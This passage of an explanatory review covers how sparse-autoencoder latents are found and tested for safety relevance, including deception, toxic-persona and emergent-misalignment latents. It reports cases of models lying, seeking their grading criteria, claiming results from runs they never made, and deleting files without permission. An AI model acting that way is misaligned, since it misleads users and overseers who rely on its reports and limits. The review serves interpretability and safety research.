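Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents for GPT-2. They used a looser test, in which a latent counts as reappearing if any latent in the other dictionary has a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing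 stable ones.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8%. The type of autoencoder mattered more. With the older design, which penalises total activity, under 1% of latents were unstable, although the reconstructions were worse. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet use a similar penalty, which is encouraging for their maps. But those dictionaries are far larger than the ones compared here, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

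As a set, the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones and fill nearly the same subspace in different runs, so they aren't pure noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 true directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of latents can cover the same plane about equally well, so a region of a map could be reproducible even if its individual latents are not.

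Changing the dictionary's size also changes which latents exist. Of the 1,536 latents in Leask and colleagues' larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. A larger dictionary may also lack latents found in a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* takes 22 safety-relevant latents that Anthropic listed for its smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and finds counterparts for only 7 in the list for the largest. However, Anthropic's lists were incomplete, and a commenter bet that a search of the full map would find more.

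All these studies match single latents, and none reports whether a latent keeps the same neighbours. Neighbours can change a lot even when each latent has a match at 0.7. If two neighbours have a similarity of 0.6, and each reappears at 0.7 with the rest of its direction random, their new similarity would be about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.29. That is twice the chance level for GPT-2, but other latents could easily be closer to each of them by then.

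Measuring this would take little compute with existing dictionaries. For each latent that appears in both runs, one could find its ten nearest neighbours in each and count how many on one list have a match on the other. Someone who wants to rely on a particular neighbourhood can do the same for a single latent if a second dictionary for the same layer is available.

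## How does a neighbourhood search find safety-relevant latents?

In a neighbourhood search, researchers start from one latent they already consider relevant, such as one for descriptions of lying, and look for more among its neighbours. A latent is safety-relevant if it has a plausible connection to harm, as latents for biological weapons or for misleading people do. Ranking the neighbours takes seconds, so most of the work is deciding which ones are relevant.

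### The procedure

There is no standard protocol, but a careful search could go like this:

1. Choose a starting latent, and write down what will count as relevant before looking at any neighbours.
2. Compute its cosine similarity with every live latent in the dictionary and take the 20 or so highest.
3. Read texts on which each of these latents fires, including texts on which it fires weakly.
4. Discard the latents that have nothing to do with the topic, and record the reason for keeping each of the others.
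5. Steer or ablate the remaining latents and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.
6. Repeat from each latent that passes.

The criteria come first because almost any latent about people can seem relevant to deception once someone knows it is close to a latent for lying.

Ranking by decoder direction requires no text, and Leask and colleagues preferred it to comparing activations partly because it takes less computation. Step 3 does require text. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from two public collections that contain none of the formatted conversations used to train Claude as an assistant. Someone looking for latents involved in lying to users should add such conversations, because otherwise the examples of lying may come mostly from film dialogue.

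Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations, so it can show the direction's effect even on text where the latent is inactive. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, which shows whether the model's current behaviour depends on that latent.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, provides a good example of how to test candidate latents. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow areas such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. From a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered with each one, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This limit is important because steering strongly enough in almost any direction will change what a model writes. They ended up with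 ten latents that caused misaligned answers in the original model and suppressed them in the retrained ones. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent. They chose their candidates by change in activity, but the same test would work on any list of candidates, including one from a neighbourhood search.

A latent can look relevant on other measures and still fail the steering test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines latents that align with the direction a model uses when it refuses a request. One latent, for words like "Sorry" and "Oops", fired on 97% of refusals. But steering with it never made the model open with an apology, even at strengths where a latent for the usual opening words had its full effect.

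### Neighbours that repeat the starting latent

A neighbour may pass a steering test only because its decoder direction is similar to the starting latent's. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examines latents in different layers of Gemma-2-9B that are similar to one influential latent in layer 28. Adding the influential latent's direction in earlier layers had a comparably strong effect. The paper concludes that the similar latents work because they add the same pattern to the residual stream.

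The same overlap exists within one dictionary. At a similarity of 0.8, steering with the neighbour also pushes along the starting latent's direction, 0.8 times as hard. To find out whether the neighbour contributes anything of its own, one can subtract the shared part and steer with what remains:

r = dⱼ − (dᵢ · dⱼ)dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the starting latent's direction and dⱼ is the neighbour's. The remainder r is perpendicular to dᵢ and has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so it must be scaled up to length one for a fair comparison. If steering with the scaled remainder still changes the behaviour, the neighbour is a real addition to the list.

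### Drift, and when to stop

Repeating the search from each new latent can lead away from the topic. A search might go from lying to secrecy, then to confidential documents, then to document formatting, with every step looking reasonable. Suppose each latent has a similarity of 0.6 with the one before and is otherwise unrelated to the earlier ones. Its similarity to the starting latent is then 0.36 after two steps, 0.22 after three and 0.08 after five. In Gemma-2-2B, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would also have a similarity of about 0.08 to the starting latent. Recording each candidate's similarity to the starting latent, as well as to the latent that led to it, helps catch this drift.

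Similarity scores alone won't always show when a search has drifted off topic. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists neighbours of five latents used to make Gemma-2-2B less toxic. A latent for strong anger had two sensible neighbours, one for profanity and one for hostility, with similarities of only 0.20 and 0.19. A latent for differing perspectives in relationships had closer neighbours, at 0.54 and 0.44, but their labels concern women's health at work and programming errors. A cut-off of 0.3 would have dropped the first pair and kept the second. However, the labels may be inaccurate, and the search covered only latents that already scored well on the task, so the anger latent may have closer neighbours that it missed.

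The most important latent can have a low similarity to the starting direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) starts from a known "evil persona" direction in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that training on risky financial advice had made misaligned. The latent that best controlled the misalignment was also the closest to this direction, but their similarity was only about 0.17. That is well above chance, at ten times the typical size for random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions. A search with a fixed threshold could still easily have missed this latent, so it is safer to rank the latents by similarity and read down the list.

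One can decide how far down the list of neighbours to read by mixing in random latents without telling the reader which they are. If the reader accepts 10% of the random latents as safety-relevant and 40% of the first 20 neighbours, those neighbours are worth reading. If the reader accepts only 11% of neighbours 81 to 100, there is little reason to read further.

The number of rounds also needs a limit. If three of every 20 neighbours pass, three rounds mean reading 20 + 60 + 180 = 260 latents, minus any repeats across lists. Repeats are useful because they show that the search is returning to the same region. In the toxicity example, the profanity latent was a neighbour of both the anger latent and a latent for vulgar sexual language. A search can reasonably end when a full round yields only repeats and latents that fail the test.

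### What Anthropic reports about the method

Templeton and colleagues searched the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet mainly by running prompts about a topic and seeing which latents fired. They write that they also uncovered "some interesting features" from the geometry of the decoder directions, for instance by inspecting nearest neighbours, but they say little about this method.

An appendix lists about 90 latents that may be relevant to safety, but it doesn't describe how the researchers found each one. According to the credits, Adam Pearce and Hoagy Cunningham developed the nearest-neighbour method, and eight other people found the safety latents. Those eight could have used the method too.

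Nine of the listed latents concern biological weapons or dangerous pathogens, and two of these have nearly identical descriptions about engineering viruses to spread more easily. They may well be close neighbours, as expected after feature splitting, but a prompt about engineered viruses could also activate several of them at once, so their presence on the list isn't evidence for either method. The ten latents under "Deception and social manipulation" include one for expressing an opinion and one for empathy. There may have been a good reason to include these two, but it isn't clear from their descriptions.

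### The forgotten word

One of Anthropic's published maps is centred on the inner-conflict latent, 1M/284095, which is number 284,095 in the dictionary of about one million. Templeton and colleagues found it while studying a false statement by Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. It can't do this, because the word remains in the conversation that it processes to produce each answer.

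The researchers looked at the latents that were active just before Claude's final answer and noticed 1M/284095, which responds to descriptions of dilemmas and people torn between options. When they clamped it, holding its activation fixed at twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget the word. Clamping another latent, 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

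This result is useful, partly because the researchers say they might not have predicted that a latent for inner conflict would be active. But it doesn't show that 1M/284095 detects lies. The latent was already active when Claude gave the false answer, and raising it further led to the true one. Perhaps it normally represents a tension between the request and what the model can do, and a large enough value makes the model write about that tension. Templeton and colleagues describe only one prompt, and don't report what random latents do at the same strength or what happens when 1M/284095 is set to zero.

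### A search around the inner-conflict latent

The researchers found this latent because it was active on a prompt, then used the map to see what surrounds it, so it is a convenient starting point for a worked example. Suppose the goal is to find other latents that affect whether Claude admits that it can't do something. Anthropic's descriptions of the neighbourhood are enough to do a first sort of the latents in it.

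| Theme among the neighbours | First decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting allegiances | Test | Claude may have to choose between complying and being accurate |
| Reluctance and guilt | Test | Both are common in stories about people who hide something |
| Logical inconsistencies | Test | Claude's claim conflicts with the conversation, which still contains the word |
| Balancing trade-offs | Hold back | This could apply to almost any request |
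| Legal conflict | Discard | The forgotten word has no connection with law |
| Relationship breakups | Discard | The conflict is between two people |

A real search would sort individual latents after reading the texts they fire on, and some would move to a different group. For example, a latent that seems to be about breakups might fire mainly when someone admits a painful truth.

Each remaining latent would then need many runs of the forgotten-word prompt at several strengths, alongside random latents clamped to the same multiples of their own maximums. Each would also need testing on a prompt where the honest answer is yes, such as a request to avoid a certain word in later replies. If clamping a latent also makes Claude deny that it can do this, the clamping has made Claude more likely to say no, rather than more honest.

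The honesty latent is already known to work, so it could serve as a check on the method. If it were among the 50 nearest neighbours of 1M/284095, a short search would find it. Templeton and colleagues don't give its rank or include honesty among the themes they describe in the neighbourhood.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run a full search of this kind from a known deceptive latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* comes close, but it ranks latents against a persona direction and doesn't explore the neighbours of the latent it finds.

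### Steering whole families

If a search finds several related latents, they could be steered together. The team that ran HDBSCAN on the decoder matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B suggested this as a safety measure, because it may be better to steer a model away from a whole family of latents than from a single one. They didn't test the idea. HDBSCAN had labelled most latents as noise, so they proposed linking any latents within a chosen distance of each other, which would let a family include some of those labelled as noise. A chain of such links can drift from one topic to another, as a repeated search can, so the choice of distance would matter a lot.

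Clamping a family of related latents together may work better than clamping one. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one latent at a time, whereas several related latents would fire together in ordinary text.

The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, although they started with many latents rather than one. Existing methods score each latent by how differently it behaves on desired and undesired text, then steer with the highest-scoring latents. Liu and colleagues replaced some of these with neighbours of the top-ranked latents, chosen from a larger pool of high-scoring latents, and weighted each neighbour in proportion to its similarity. They tested this with four scoring methods on three tasks, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B.

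The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The gains for reducing toxicity ranged from 0.02 points (73.77% to 73.79%) to 4.5 points (80.8% to 85.3%). Adding too many neighbours weakened the effect.

A separate comparison shows more directly that similarity matters. Neighbours beat the same number of random latents from the pool by 2 to 6 points, though the baseline scores in this comparison don't match those in the main results. Some of the advantage could also come from the greater length of the neighbours' summed vector. Five unit vectors with pairwise similarity 0.6 have a sum of length √(5 + 20 × 0.6), or about 4.1, compared with √5, or about 2.2, if they are perpendicular. A test of families should scale both sums to the same length.

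### Latents for suicide risk

In a classifier for signs of suicidal thinking, the relevant latents are those for risk factors such as bullying or hopelessness. Ghanadian and colleagues found these latents by their activations, assigning each latent to the topic whose posts activated it most on average. To see whether the latents for a topic lie together, they then coloured one topic at a time on maps of two classifiers, the first trained only on real posts and the second partly on synthetic ones.

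This rule can assign a topic even to a latent that responds to commas. If the 4,096 latents were split evenly among 13 topics, each topic would get about 300, whether or not those latents had anything to do with suicide risk. A coloured point is therefore only a candidate, and someone would still have to read the texts that activate its latent.

The researchers also measured how differently each classifier represents posts on a risk topic and unrelated Reddit posts. They averaged the latents' activations over each set and took the cosine distance between the two averages.

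| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on real and synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance was larger in the second classifier for 11 of the 13 topics in the full table. However, the test posts on risk topics were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real. A classifier trained partly on synthetic posts may have learned to recognise their style, which would increase the distance whatever the topic. Style can't be the only factor, since the distance fell for hopelessness and unemployment.

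How well a neighbourhood search works may also depend on what the model was trained on. The immigration latents were scattered on the first classifier's map, so a search from one of them might not reach the others. Ghanadian and colleagues left steering and ablating latents to future work, so it isn't known whether these latents affect either classifier's decisions.

### A latent about deception is not evidence of deceiving

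A model needs to represent deception to understand a novel about a con artist, so the existence of a deception latent does not show whether the model deceives anyone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Claude about itself, one of the active latents represented AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They point out that a model might use such a latent while describing itself as harmless.

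Steering is also inconclusive. When the researchers clamped a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum activation, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can produce deception, but not that it does so under normal conditions.

Models can also lie while latents labelled "deception" are inactive. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which each was secretly the leader of one side and could win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In the dictionaries for Gemma 2, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, although one for secrecy fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down did not stop the lies, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

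These results are preliminary, and lying in a game where lying is a normal move may differ from deceiving a real user. They are still a reason to choose starting latents carefully. The researchers found theirs by searching labels, which can turn up a latent that responds to stories about betrayal, and its neighbours will probably respond to similar stories.

The word "deception" also covers quite different behaviour. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, found 112 deception-related latents in Qwen3-4B by following causal links from words like "hidden" and "confidential" instead of looking at neighbours. They counted the model as deceptive when it kept a password-like string secret as instructed, which many people would call confidentiality. Turning down the ten most common latents made the model reveal the secret every time it had previously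 withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the secret in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but had the opposite effect in half the cases where it had withheld it, making it reveal the secret.

To show that a model is deceiving, we have to compare what it does when it lies with what it does when it tells the truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a few latents that are active almost only when the model is told to be truthful, and others that are active almost only when it is told to deceive. This evidence is closer to behaviour than a latent's label is, but the latents may be responding to the difference in instructions. *Rift* (2026) compares lies and truthful answers about the same facts, and includes lies that the model made up itself. A measure called residual rank was higher for each of these lies than for the matching truthful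 answer, even when the model was told to make the lie sound natural.

A similar comparison could test a latent from a neighbourhood search. The prompts should never mention lying, and the model should sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth about the same facts. The test should also include truthful summaries of stories about liars. A latent that fires on the summaries but not on the model's own lies represents deception as a topic, however close it is to the starting latent.

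## What does a neighbourhood search miss that other searches find?

A neighbourhood search can miss relevant latents that are far apart in decoder space, because it ranks latents only by how close their decoder directions are to that of a starting latent. Other searches can find these latents by using information that decoder directions don't contain, such as which latents fire on a prompt or affect an answer.

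### Running prompts through the model

Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries mainly with targeted prompts, usually a handful at a time. In the simplest cases, they ran a single prompt and looked at the latents that fired most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were a latent for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The neighbourhood of the bridge latent also includes latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which don't appear in this prompt.

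The strongest latents on a prompt often respond to its punctuation, grammar or wording instead of its topic. To remove these, the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only the latents that fired on every positive example and no negative ones. They sometimes had Claude write the examples, such as ones of various AIs pretending to be good. To study how the model represents itself, they asked it four questions like "How do you feel?" and dropped any latent that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included some for robots, for being trapped and for ghosts, a topic few people would have thought to search for.

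With enough examples, researchers can train a simple classifier on the latents' activations and see which latents it relies on. Templeton and colleagues found their latent for unsafe code this way, using a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs.

A filter that keeps only latents that fire on every prompt can drop relevant ones. For example, if ten prompts describe ten kinds of deception, a latent for forged documents may fire on only one of them. A neighbourhood search starting from a more general deception latent that passed the filter might recover it.

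### The latents behind an answer

Attribution estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researcher picks two tokens, such as the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and asks what each latent adds to the difference between their scores:

attribution of latent i = fᵢ(x) × (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The gradient g measures how much the score difference changes for a small change in each coordinate of the model's activation. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 and a g · d of 0.01, while another has an activation of 2 and a g · d of 0.5. The first contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the second contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is ten times as much although the second latent is a fifth as active.

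Attribution only approximates the effect of removing a latent, because that effect may not be proportional to the latent's activation. Ablation measures the effect directly but requires a separate run of the model for every latent at every position where it fires. Templeton and colleagues used both methods in two case studies and found a correlation of 0.8 between the results.

One case study used the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers compared the correct answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. These look like steps in working out the answer, but three of them were far from the most active latents on the prompt:

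| Latent | Rank by activation |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |
| California | 97th |
| Los Angeles | 162nd |

Someone who read only the 50 most active latents would have missed all three. The ten latents with the largest ablation effects included three of the ten most active latents and eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

A decoder neighbourhood might have helped here. The Lakers latent could well be close to the Kobe Bryant latent, and a second step from the Los Angeles latent could lead to the California latent, although Templeton and colleagues don't report these similarities. The capitals latent would be harder to reach because its only connection with Kobe Bryant is this question.

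Decoder directions are the same for every prompt, so even a neighbourhood that contained all five latents could not show that they matter to this answer. When the researchers instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents did not.

Decoder similarity gives some indication of a latent's potential influence. The factor g · dᵢ depends only on direction, so a near-duplicate of the Lakers latent would push the answer towards Sacramento about as much if it fired equally strongly. A latent that doesn't fire gets an attribution score of zero, however similar it is to one that does. A neighbourhood search can still find it, and it might become important if the question were worded differently.

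Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". Comparing Sacramento with other tokens sometimes brought up general latents for trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, attribution found mostly latents for the input or output words. Attribution was useful in a safety case, however. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to the "cannot" in Claude's refusal was a general harm latent, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

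### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model's behaviour, researchers can look for latents whose activity has also changed. Wang and colleagues used this method to study GPT-4o's malicious answers, an example of emergent misalignment, and found several sarcasm latents as well as the toxic persona latent. Someone investigating a model trained on bad car advice would have had little reason to start a neighbourhood search from a sarcasm latent.

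The size of a latent's change was only a rough guide to its effect. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their change on 44 test prompts, the most effective one, the toxic persona latent, came tenth. The other nine latents on their final list ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a cut-off at 200 would have excluded six of the ten.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied a similar method to four open models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. In each of three fields (medicine, law and security), they took the 200 latents whose activity was most elevated in the harmful copy and the 200 whose activity was most reduced. They then read the latents' labels and chose about 30 per model to test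 by steering.

A fifth of the chosen latents caused misaligned answers. The most effective, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" one. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from the harmful training. But how much a latent changed did not predict its effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also reports that researchers struggled to find a clear correlation between how much latents changed during the later stages of training and what they did when steered.

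Choosing latents by label worked much better than choosing them at random. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues compared the two, 50 random latents from the same pool of 200 produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents chosen by label. This supports using text search over labels to narrow down candidates, even though individual labels contain errors. The search itself needs only a few words and a labelled dictionary.

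Even if none of 50 random latents has an effect, that doesn't show that the labels identified most of the relevant latents. The true share in the pool could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a pool of 200, that would be about 12 latents, twice the six found if one in five of 30 chosen latents has an effect.

The ten latents in GPT-4o have decoder directions that are more similar to one another than those of random latents, and the four that concern sarcasm are the closest. A neighbourhood search from one of these might have found some of the others. But Wang and colleagues compared only the ten, so it is unclear how many of the other 2.1 million latents lie closer to each of them.

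Wang and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what misbehaviour to look for, whereas the investigators in Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective had to discover what the model had learned to pursue. To see how their method might work without that knowledge, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were all in the top 100, but two of the original ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

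The results also depend on which misbehaviour the researchers measure. The same team did a preliminary study of a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating at programming tasks. A latent for one character deceiving another made the model more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, but the toxic persona latent did not.

### Searches in recent system cards

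For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an autoencoder at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and listed concepts of concern in advance, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and awareness of being tested. An automated system wrote pairs of contrasting prompts to find latents for each concept. The researchers added others they had noticed while reading records of suspicious behaviour.

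The researchers then used these latents to search records of the model's training. The system flagged a record when a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set, and another Claude model sorted the flagged records into groups. The researchers discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one remaining case, a latent for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would be used to grade it.

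According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic often start with records of worrying behaviour and then identify the important latents active in them. This ties each latent to something the model did, which a neighbourhood search can't do, but someone must notice the behaviour first.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also searching without a dictionary. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's activations into descriptions in ordinary language. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used such descriptions to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. In one case, an early version of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won "in my runs", although it had no way to run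 the code. According to the descriptions of its activations at that point, it had never run the experiment and was making up the results.

This kind of search doesn't require picking a latent or a concept in advance. But its descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic warned in April that a similar tool could invent details. The descriptions also have no decoder neighbourhood, so finding related latents still requires a dictionary.

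Each of the searches that use a dictionary has its own requirements and typical misses:

| Search | Needs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One good example | Latents that don't fire on it |
| Positive and negative prompts | Examples with and without the concept | Latents for only some of the examples |
| Attribution | An answer and an alternative | Latents that are inactive or affect other answers |
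| Label search | A labelled dictionary | Latents with wrong or vague labels |
| Before-and-after comparison | Two versions of the model | Latents whose activity hardly changed |
| Neighbourhood | A relevant latent | Latents with very different directions |

### Distant directions, other layers and missing latents

A direction can affect a behaviour without resembling the obvious direction for it. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more likely, apparently because the model paused less often to think.

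These vectors come from stories about emotions, like those on Anthropic's emotion map, and are not dictionary latents, but they still illustrate the problem. The ten emotion vectors most similar to a latent for unsafe and risky code are all for unpleasant, agitated emotions. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Someone searching outward from the unsafe-code latent would have reached anger long before calm.

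A neighbourhood search can also miss relevant latents in other layers, because a dictionary normally covers only one. Templeton and colleagues suspect that attribution sometimes found nothing interesting because the important steps happened before or after the middle of the model. Vetter and colleagues searched two or three layers in each of their models and found all the latents that caused misalignment in the middle layers. The early layers mostly showed changes related to the structure of the prompt, and the later layers mostly showed changes related to the structure of the answer.

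If dictionaries exist for several layers, one prompt can produce candidate latents in all of them, whereas a neighbourhood search would normally need a new starting latent in each layer. Neither approach fully solves what Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition, where a model builds up a single property over several layers. A dictionary for a middle layer can't capture what later layers add.

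Some concepts have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they ran a short prompt that named it, took the five most active latents on the last token and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically indicated that borough. This may have missed latents that were outside the top five or poorly labelled, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

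A neighbourhood search can't start from a latent that doesn't exist. Running a prompt about the missing borough would show which broader latents the autoencoder uses instead, perhaps one for suburbs and one for London. A rare method of sabotage might likewise appear only as a combination of latents for computer security and secrecy. Larger dictionaries would help, but Templeton and colleagues think theirs may be orders of magnitude too small. They estimate that finding all the latents in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

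### Estimating how many latents a search missed

The overlap between two searches of the same dictionary can give a rough estimate of how many relevant latents both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a neighbourhood search finds 18 relevant latents, a prompt search finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The neighbourhood search found 12 of the prompt search's 24, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant latents, and it found 18, there must be 36 in total:

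18 × 24 / 12 = 36

Together the searches found 18 + 24 − 12 = 30 different latents, so about six of the estimated 36 are still missing. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 48 with 9 shared latents or about 29 with 15.

The calculation assumes that a latent found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the same latents more easily, such as those that fire often and have clear labels. Suppose there are really 60 relevant latents, and 24 of them fire so rarely and have such vague labels that neither search can find them. If the searches work independently on the other 36, they can produce the same numbers as above. The estimate would still be 36, because it uses only the latents that the searches found, and the searches would have missed 30 latents instead of six.

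A shared test can cause the same problem. When Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview strongly towards the unsafe-code latent in a case where it had looked for passwords and other credentials, the model often refused to continue. A test that counted only increases in the bad behaviour would have rejected this latent, whichever search had found it.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If the two searches favour different latents, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. Irrelevant latents also inflate the estimate, because they are less likely to appear on both lists. If three of the 18 latents on one list and six of the 24 on the other are irrelevant, and none of those is shared, the estimate falls to 15 × 18 / 12, or about 23. Anyone using this method should therefore check every candidate before counting.

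Vetter and colleagues found four latents that cause misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. Arditi and Chen had reported three of them in 2025 after a different selection process. By the same reasoning, this overlap implies that the earlier search had found about three quarters of the relevant latents. With only four latents, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Three quarters is probably too high, because both teams used the same dictionary and studied the same kind of misbehaviour.
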